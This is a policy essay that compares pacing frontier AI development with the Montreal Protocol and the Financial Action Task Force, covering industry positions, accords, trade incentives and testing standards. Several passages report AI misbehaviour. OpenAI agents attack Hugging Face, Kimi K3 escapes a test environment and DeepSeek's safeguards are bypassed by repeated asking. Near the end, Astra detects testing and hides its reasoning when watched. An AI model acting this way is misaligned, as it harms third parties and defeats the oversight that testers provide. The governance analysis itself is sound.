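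The diplomacy was slow too. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) traces it from a United Nations plan of action in 1977 to a working group that began drafting in January 1982. The group could not agree on any cuts, so it proposed a framework convention. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states had to cooperate on research and future measures but did not have to give up any CFCs. Six countries, including the United States and Canada, proposed a resolution calling for talks on a protocol.

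In May 1985, two months after the signing, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and no scientific model had predicted it. But nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. Research flights over Antarctica found strong evidence of chlorine's role only in September 1987, the same month governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

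#### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986, three months before the protocol talks began, the Alliance said it would accept a worldwide limit on the growth of CFC production capacity, and DuPont called for a global limit on emissions. According to the Stimson Center account, opposition faded once companies saw controls as inevitable. That explanation leaves open why controls seemed inevitable and why DuPont objected to them less than before.

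American law partly explains why US producers of CFCs supported a treaty. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding whether to do so. American producers therefore faced the possibility of strict rules at home that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind both.

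James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied DuPont's strategy, put more weight on profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity and brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Substitutes would cost more and could be patented, and a company with DuPont's laboratories could expect to do well in the new market. This is plausible, but DuPont did not have the substitutes ready and then ask for a ban, as some accounts suggest. In 1986 it said it needed about five more years to develop them, and it opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs.

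The lawsuit probably explains the 1986 change better than the science does, and the new evidence explains the 1988 change. Both changes were affordable because the business was small.

#### The terms of 1987

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% in the mid-1990s, and halve it by the end of the decade. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could wait ten years before starting.

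Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, starting one year after the protocol entered into force. Later, they had to restrict exports to non-members and stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The parties also considered banning goods made using CFCs, such as electronics, but decided it would be impractical. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt. According to the Stimson Center, one source counted only 15 manufacturers of the chemicals, so a country outside the protocol would soon have had few places left to buy them.

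#### The fund and the later cuts

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Hundreds of millions of their people had no refrigerator, and both governments objected to paying more for chemicals that Western companies would own. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries. China and India then joined. Seven donor countries and seven recipients run the fund, and a decision needs a majority of each group as well as two-thirds overall. By November 2023, donors had paid in about $5 billion.

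At the same meeting the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because tightening the limits on a chemical already listed requires only a vote, and the result binds every party, including those that voted against it. Parties must review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The parties have amended the protocol five times, most recently in 2016 to reduce a group of substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

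Some businesses still resisted or evaded the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. American farmers, who used the pesticide methyl bromide on crops such as strawberries, won exemptions that delayed its phase-out for years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and an environmental group traced much of the increase to illegal production in China. The ozone layer should still recover by the middle of this century.

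### How a trade rule can change the incentives

Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it makes cuts itself, so each has some reason to leave the cuts to others. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed this incentive, because staying outside the treaty cost a country more as more countries joined.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten did so, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5. But a country deciding on its own gets only 1 back from its own restraint. Restraint therefore leaves it 2.5 worse off, however many others restrain themselves, so it never chooses restraint.

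Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other, and that each trading link is worth 1 to each of the two countries. If there are already k members, an outsider that joins gains k links with them and loses its links with the other 9 − k outsiders. Its total gain is therefore k − (9 − k) − 2.5, or 2k − 11.5.

| Existing members (k) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
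| Outsider's gain from joining | −11.5 | −5.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

An outsider still loses by joining a group of five members but gains by joining a group of six, and every country that joins makes membership more attractive to the next. The trade rule thus creates two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does. Moving from the first to the second is difficult because the earliest members bear the burden of restraint and also lose most of their trade.

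Requiring a minimum number of founding members solves this problem. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until seven countries have ratified it. A country risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no duties until the seventh ratifies. Once the treaty is in force, each of the seven has six partners and would lose 0.5 by leaving, while the other three countries would gain by joining. A minimum of six would be less stable, because each member would have only five partners and would do better to leave unless it trusted a seventh country to join soon. Counting benefits, costs and trade together, each member would get 7.5 in a treaty of six, 9.5 in a treaty of seven and 15.5 in a treaty of ten, compared with 9 without a treaty.

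The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it, and those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. The consumption requirement matters because eleven small countries could have supplied the ratifications without doing much for the ozone layer.

The example assumes that members will actually cut off trade, which would hurt them too. With CFCs the threat was believable, since members' own companies would otherwise have lost business to factories abroad. Nearly every country eventually joined, but it is hard to say how much the rule contributed, because the evidence of damage was growing and the fund was paying for substitutes at the same time. The United States didn't need the threat, because the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's benefits to Americans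 were more than a hundred times its costs. Trade pressure probably mattered most for countries that expected a smaller benefit.

### Which AI companies want limits

The AI industry has divided much earlier in the debate than the CFC producers did. Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for limits. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic would pause only if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. This condition works like a minimum number of founding members, because Anthropic would not have to stop until enough competitors had made the same promise.

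Over the following weeks, the heads of three American laboratories published plans for regulation, which are compared in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, with legal power to block a release and fines based on revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum, led by Washington, that would set standards and make access to the technology conditional on following them.

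#### The employees' statement

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

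The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their workforces. Senior researchers signed in disproportionate numbers, so the statement is good evidence of worry among the people who know the systems best, but it doesn't show what most employees think. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

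#### Amodei's plan and its supporters

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger.

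Under his plan, every frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He used "pacing" to mean allowing enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that it is safe, rather than stopping work.

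Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI's evaluators similar access. Elon Musk and Hassabis also supported a slower pace. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Those delays cost money, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its endorsements are, though a company that pauses for two weeks may still oppose a two-year limit.

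#### The opponents

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after Amodei's essay. He argued that each laboratory already has enough reason to be careful, because customers do not want agents that ignore instructions and companies are legally liable for the harm they cause. In a post quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to improve its security without asking anyone else to wait. He did favour independent evaluators, and suggested that other companies follow Meta in devoting most of their computing power to products instead of self-improving AI.

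Liability gives companies an incentive to prevent ordinary harm. That incentive is much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay the full damages. Liability also gives no protection to a careful company whose rivals are careless.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, wants the United States to move as fast as it can, although he told CBS News that this should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He wants lawmakers to regulate products, according to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such rules would take effect when a company sells something, so they would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test and involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

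### The voluntary accord and the leaked bill

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. Altman said companies could start without it. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

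Lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California urged all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A limit set by government would largely avoid the antitrust problem with companies coordinating. DuPont and its competitors didn't have to agree among themselves on how much to produce, because governments set the limits.

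The White House chose a voluntary code. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

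Trump called the White House's AI safety pact morally binding, but it carries no penalties and companies need not publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The pact also does not limit the pace of development, which is presumably why Nvidia and Meta could sign it alongside Anthropic. Still, the six companies accepted outside auditors in principle, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law.

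In October 2026, Politico published a leaked, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

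Amodei had spent the summer calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, but it could seldom have used that power under this bill, because it is very hard to prove that an unreleased model will cause an imminent catastrophe. A company drafting a bill may well ask for less than it wants in order to get something passed. Even so, governments that hope for industry support should look at the bills a company circulates as well as its chief executive's essays.

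### What restraint would cost

Shortly after Amodei's essay, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. DuPont, which came to support limits on CFCs, is about the closest example, but it was never in danger of bankruptcy because 98% of its revenue came from other products.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, in an offering that the New Indian Express said could value the company at more than $2 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure covers all the revenue the company could conceivably compete for, so it is closer to a sales pitch than a forecast, but buyers of the shares will be paying for rapid growth. The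 rest of the economy is exposed too. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations for AI, and that those shares made up a record third of the country's wealth. Finance ministers could ignore a fall in CFC sales in 1987, but they could not ignore a fall of that size in AI shares.

Frontier AI also lacks the kind of cheap substitute that replaced CFCs. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, so a different gas could meet their needs at a slightly higher price. If a rule prohibits building a model that can do a week's work unsupervised, customers who want one have no equivalent to buy. The gains from frontier AI, such as new medicines, could also be far larger than anything CFCs provided, so giving them up for two years would be a real sacrifice for a government.

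The comparison is less unfavourable if the limit only delays new models. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and customers would only miss out on improvements during the delay. Zuckerberg himself expects buyers to come to prefer trustworthy models. If they do, safety work will earn back some of its cost, and a well-tested model would be something like a substitute for a rushed one, though nobody has yet shown that customers will pay much more for it.

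### Whose interests the proposals serve

Some critics think the calls for restraint are mainly a way to keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies his argument to pacing AI development, saying that established companies can afford audits and lawyers but new ones cannot. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has also agreed to pay Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

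Amodei answered the first charge in August, telling critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). He also said that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. These exemptions would protect most start-ups, but not companies that are large enough to fall under the rules and still behind the leaders, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently ahead.

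Who benefits depends largely on how governments write the limit. A ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, while a limit on the rate of improvement would keep developers in the same order, with Anthropic near the front. Amodei's plan is closer to a limit on the rate, and he writes that developers could use the extra time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". This commercial interest does not make the plan wrong, since DuPont also expected to do well under the Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer is recovering. But because of it, governments should set the limits themselves and pay for evaluators who don't depend on the companies they examine.

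### Whether companies could all gain

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from this summer, argues more hopefully that a slowdown would be good business for every AI company. It says customers are years away from making full use of the models they already have, while each new generation costs more to build. Any company that stopped spending while the others continued would fall behind, but all of them would be better off if they stopped together.

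Suppose two companies split a market worth 100 a year equally and each spends 30 on its next model, leaving each a profit of 20. If a binding rule cuts both companies' spending to 10 and they still split the market equally, each makes 40. If only one company cuts its spending to 10, its sales might fall to 25, leaving it a profit of 15 while its rival makes 45. Without a binding rule, each company will therefore keep racing, but both have good reason to lobby for one.

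The rule doubles their profits only because the market stays the same size. If racing would have produced models good enough to expand the market to 160, each company would have made 50 by racing, and the rule would cost it 10. Companies therefore gain from a slowdown if their future revenue will come mostly from customers learning to use current models, but not if it will come from abilities that only the next models will have. Anthropic's $30 trillion market presumably includes a good deal of revenue from those new abilities.

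The post also overstates its case in promising that *every* AI company would gain. In the example, the two developers save 40 between them, and much of that would have gone to Nvidia and other suppliers, so Huang's opposition is consistent with his company's financial interests. Meta might also lose if a limit on the rate of progress kept it from catching up. The post concedes that a slowdown would probably lower share prices but prefers a managed fall now to a worse one later, though few politicians would want to be responsible for the managed fall.

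### Trade pressure between countries

Altman's forum comes closest of the companies' proposals to the trade rule in the Montreal Protocol. Only countries that followed the standards would get access to the best models. The US government has already shown that it can withhold a model. Nolan notes that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks this summer to comply with US export controls.

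The threat would work on many countries that have no frontier developers of their own, but the restraint of the United States and China matters most, and each can fall back on its own models. In the ten-country example, an outsider that needs the others less might gain only 0.2 from each trading link instead of 1. The last country outside a nine-member treaty would then regain trade worth 1.8 by joining but lose a net 2.5 from restraint, so it would stay out. Open-weight models weaken the pressure further, because a country can keep a model it has downloaded even if its government refuses to sign. Chips are harder to copy and might give governments more leverage.

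A trade restriction also has to end when the other side complies. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the protocol or by meeting its limits without joining. If the United States withholds its technology from a rival whatever the rival does, it gives the rival no incentive to accept restraint and encourages it to develop its own technology.

For the same reason, an AI agreement should set its minimum membership by share of frontier development as well as by number of countries. The 32 states that support the September call for control of frontier models would easily meet a threshold of eleven ratifications, but would fall far short of one set at two-thirds of the world's frontier training. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the employees' statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start, because their commitment would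 sway many other countries.

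## Shared technical standards

Governments that have agreed on what each will give up can still spend years arguing over definitions. A shared standard is a definition, test or safety practice that several states accept as the measure of compliance. It saves time because negotiators can refer to it instead of writing their own. The WHO's members had no shared definition to use for the pathogens in their annex.

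A standard can also keep an agreement up to date. If a treaty requires members to follow the current version of a technical code, the duty changes whenever specialists revise the code, and no parliament has to ratify the change. Governments are reluctant to accept rules they haven't read, so they usually keep a right to object within a fixed period. Some standards, such as the Basel Committee's capital rules, work without any treaty. The rules against money laundering went further and changed the criminal law of most countries.

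### The Financial Action Task Force

In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Paris. They were worried that drug traffickers were using banks to disguise their profits as honest income. A short paragraph in their closing declaration created the Financial Action Task Force. By April 1990 its 16 members had written forty recommendations, including that states make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

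Many of the task force's rules already existed. A UN convention of December 1988 required its parties to criminalise laundering drug money, and the Basel Committee published principles on identifying customers in the same month. The task force collected these rules, extended them and later began checking whether countries followed them. It is still small, with a staff of 65 according to the American think tank CNAS (2022), because private banks do most of the daily work.

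Members assess one another. Officials from several other countries read a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and interview regulators, police and bankers. They grade the country on whether its laws match each of the 40 recommendations, and separately on whether its system gets results in 11 areas, such as convicting money launderers. The full membership discusses the report before publication.

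A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the task force can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The worst cases go on the "black list". Members must check transactions with these countries more closely, and the task force can ask for stronger measures. Only Iran and North Korea were on the black list for several years, until the task force added Myanmar in October 2022.

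The lists hurt mainly because of how banks react to them. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined heavily (HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012) and lose the partner banks it needs for payments in dollars. Many banks would rather stop doing business in a listed country than take that risk. The FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* calls banks "unofficial market enforcers".

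Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the task force called an emergency meeting and adopted eight recommendations on terrorist financing. These built on earlier legal work. A 1999 UN convention had already defined the financing of terrorism, and on 28 September the Security Council had ordered every state to make it a crime. In its first recommendation, the task force told states to carry out those UN texts.

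#### Effects and complaints

The effect on laws is well documented. The task force named 23 countries and territories in its first series of blacklists, in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all of them had done enough to be removed. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listing led international banks to move money away from listed countries, and that many more states passed laws against terrorist financing as a result. In a 2021 working paper, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That is a very large effect, and it is hard to separate completely from the effect of the problems that got the country listed.

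The effect on crime is much less clear. In 2022 the task force reported that countries' laws met 76% of its requirements, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that most countries were still poor at using them. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. In 2013 the task force began grading results as well as laws, to discourage governments from passing laws and then hardly ever prosecuting anyone under them. But an April 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, still argued that the task force's mandate should focus on reducing crime.

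Other critics question the task force's legitimacy because its 40 members write rules that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow. Being listed mostly hurts small countries, and charities and migrants sending money home can lose their accounts because a bank finds them too risky. This year's evaluation of the United States is a good test of whether the same rules apply to a powerful member. Bullough's *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy* accuses the Trump administration of breaking an American promise to reveal who owns shell companies. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* expresses hope that the task force can still influence Washington when few other international bodies can. But it is hard to believe that banks would abandon New York if the United States were listed.

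### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, both UN agencies, also assess governments and leave it to other countries to act on the results. In 2015 the aviation agency publicly warned Thailand about its supervision of airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the American regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. The agency withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand reorganised its supervision. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that neglect the rules.

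Unlike the task force, both organisations rest on treaties, which made them slower to create. States signed the maritime organisation's founding convention in 1948, and it entered into force ten years later. But both organisations can now change technical rules fairly quickly. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment normally takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping by tonnage, object. A state that doesn't respond is treated as having accepted the amendment. The task force is still the more tempting model for AI, because faster amendments later don't help anyone who needs a body next year.

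### A task force for AI

Trager (2026) sees little hope at present for a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he proposed a standards body for AI that governments could set up through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. He thinks they could build it within months.

Members would adopt common safety standards and write them into their own law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might also require outside monitoring and testing, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries, and could refuse to sell other countries the equipment for making advanced chips.

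The body would gather information without sending inspectors into companies. Trager writes that it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires developers to report incidents. It could also collect data from the firms that rent out computing power, and leading developers could agree to share information directly.

Most of this design comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organisation. The organisation would certify governments rather than companies, partly because a government with frontier developers would rather have its own regulator examine them than let in foreigners who might learn how the models work. The paper also proposes a way to get reluctant members to enforce the rules. A country would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep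 its own certificate. If Japan, say, kept buying AI services from an uncertified country, it would lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcement, rather than to achieve it as they normally do.

The 2023 paper set a target of six months after a global summit for agreeing on the body's structure, but the standards themselves would take longer. The Financial Action Task Force similarly had recommendations in nine months but published no blacklist until 2000. A declaration, a small staff and a first set of standards are therefore plausible within months, but a system that can make a reluctant country change its law is much less so.

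Such a body might also have little influence over the countries that matter most. Trager expects Beijing and Washington to join if their trading partners do. But the smaller countries that changed their banking laws depended on access to dollars, while most countries that might refuse American AI depend on it. A large bloc such as the European Union could make exclusion costly for American companies, though its own businesses would suffer too.

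In a 2023 paper, Trager and his co-authors assumed that the leading AI countries would have national regulators before an international body began certifying them. The American federal government still relies mostly on voluntary arrangements for frontier models. A standards body could publicize this, but an administration that is proud of its policy might not mind. The paper also left out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, partly because arms control is slow. This exclusion keeps the first agreement manageable but exempts some of the systems that rivals fear most.

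Wagman (2026), who spent years designing and evaluating the task force's standards, also prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model. She argues that private companies build AI on commercial networks that already reach everywhere, as banks do, and that the task force changed behaviour without waiting decades for ratification. Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more sceptical of any single institution, because AI raises too many different problems for too many actors. That is a good reason to give a new body a narrow job, but it doesn't show that setting safety standards for a handful of frontier developers is too big a job.

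A new body might also have a competitor. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in China. The United States did not sign. On the American side, CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an industry-funded body, like the one Hassabis prefers, judge international standards. If Washington and Beijing each certified their own friends, certification would be weak evidence of safety.

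### The standards that already exist

China's main text on frontier risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published in September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test environment into real systems. The preface also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself at a rate people may not be able to foresee or control. Read alone, the risk sections might suggest that China has rules much like those American safety researchers want.

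But the framework is guidance, and China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. Some of these companies must pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao said in an interview with The Indian Express. No independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. The framework can still influence companies because regulators may judge them against it during inspections, as the law professor Wen Yuheng said in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

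The United States has a voluntary federal process under a June 2026 executive order, and some states have binding laws. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts the order with the duties under Californian and EU law. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers risk assessment, security and incident reporting.

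| | US federal order | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | No duty; companies volunteer | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A model on the EU market, normally trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Offering a generative AI service to the public on the mainland |
| Main risks named | Cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI, loss of control | The same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | In binding rules: illegal content, personal data, harm to users. In guidance: also loss of control and deceived testers |
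| Who tests | The government | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | The developer or an outside tester, with checks by regulators |
| Who gets access | The government, for up to 30 days before wider release | No outsider by right | The Commission, which can demand it | Regulators, who can inspect training data and algorithms |

*The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports the 30-day limit and says the order expressly creates no licensing scheme.

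Despite their similar wording, the four sets of rules leave it uncertain whether anyone had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year. All the texts except the federal order mention loss of control, and most people would call the attack an example of it. California requires a report when loss of control causes death or injury, but the attack caused neither. Another California clause, on models that deceive their developers, might apply, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's duties cover models that companies put on its market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model involved. China's service rules would probably not cover a purely internal test by a Chinese developer either.

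A common definition of loss of control would help, but the existing ones differ. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the term appears in Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU code without a shared meaning that officials can act on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Chinese policy of May 2026 refers to "operational loss of control" by agents and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. A common definition would have to be narrow enough to avoid thousands of reports about agents that ignored an instruction, but broad enough to cover what happened in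 July.

The Chinese list of risks is also much longer than the American ones. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, points out that it includes threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare". The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off a country's supply of chips and software. The United States would not sign a standard that classed its own export controls as a risk. A shared standard would have to cover only the few risks that appear on every list and leave the rest to each country.

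The Standard reports that China is drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, possibly the first anywhere. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also begun building a state benchmark for testing models, though it addresses data leaks and invented answers as well as larger dangers.

Company policies don't provide a shared standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the twelve leading companies set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A company's own thresholds can also be vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic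 replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI safety and security institutes have started to build common methods by testing the same models. In their first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, whether it invented answers, and how well it performed in several languages. Small differences in how they ran the tests noticeably changed the results. A second round in 2025 included more institutes and languages, and a third that year tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. The participants found that they had to agree on details such as how many attempts an agent gets, and have people check the verdicts when one AI model graded another.

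These exercises were meant to improve methods, so nobody passed or failed. Like the Basel Committee's early meetings, they are useful because the people who would have to write a standard have already seen where their measurements disagree. In December 2025 the network changed its name to stress measurement and evaluation instead of safety. China is still not part of it, although the United States has said it expects to exchange testing practices with Beijing.

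An institute can test some Chinese models without anyone's permission, because developers publish the weights. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* says Britain's institute reported in July that it could get around DeepSeek's protections against cyber misuse by asking again. In August another Chinese model, Kimi K3, bypassed the institute's test environment. Foreign testers can't test closed American models as freely. CFR's article says companies decide what access outside evaluators get, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

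### Why a test score is weaker than a capital ratio

A bank's capital ratio, such as the 7% in Basel III, directly measures how large a loss its shareholders can absorb. Banks do manipulate the figures, for example by underestimating how risky a loan is, but the accounts provide a record that auditors can check and prosecutors can use as evidence.

The result of an AI model test depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 2% success rate. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and with 200 attempts it is about 98%. Better tools or instructions can raise the figure further. A test in which every attempt fails therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Agreeing on the number of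 attempts usefully makes two countries' results comparable, but criminals won't keep to that number, so they may succeed more often than the results suggest.

The score also has no fixed relation to harm. Nobody knows how much more damage would result if a model scored 80% on a hacking test instead of 60%, because that depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims defend themselves. Regulators chose the 7% for banks partly by looking at losses in past crises. No comparable record exists for catastrophic AI failures, and the July attack is only one case.

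Models that recognise tests are an even harder problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

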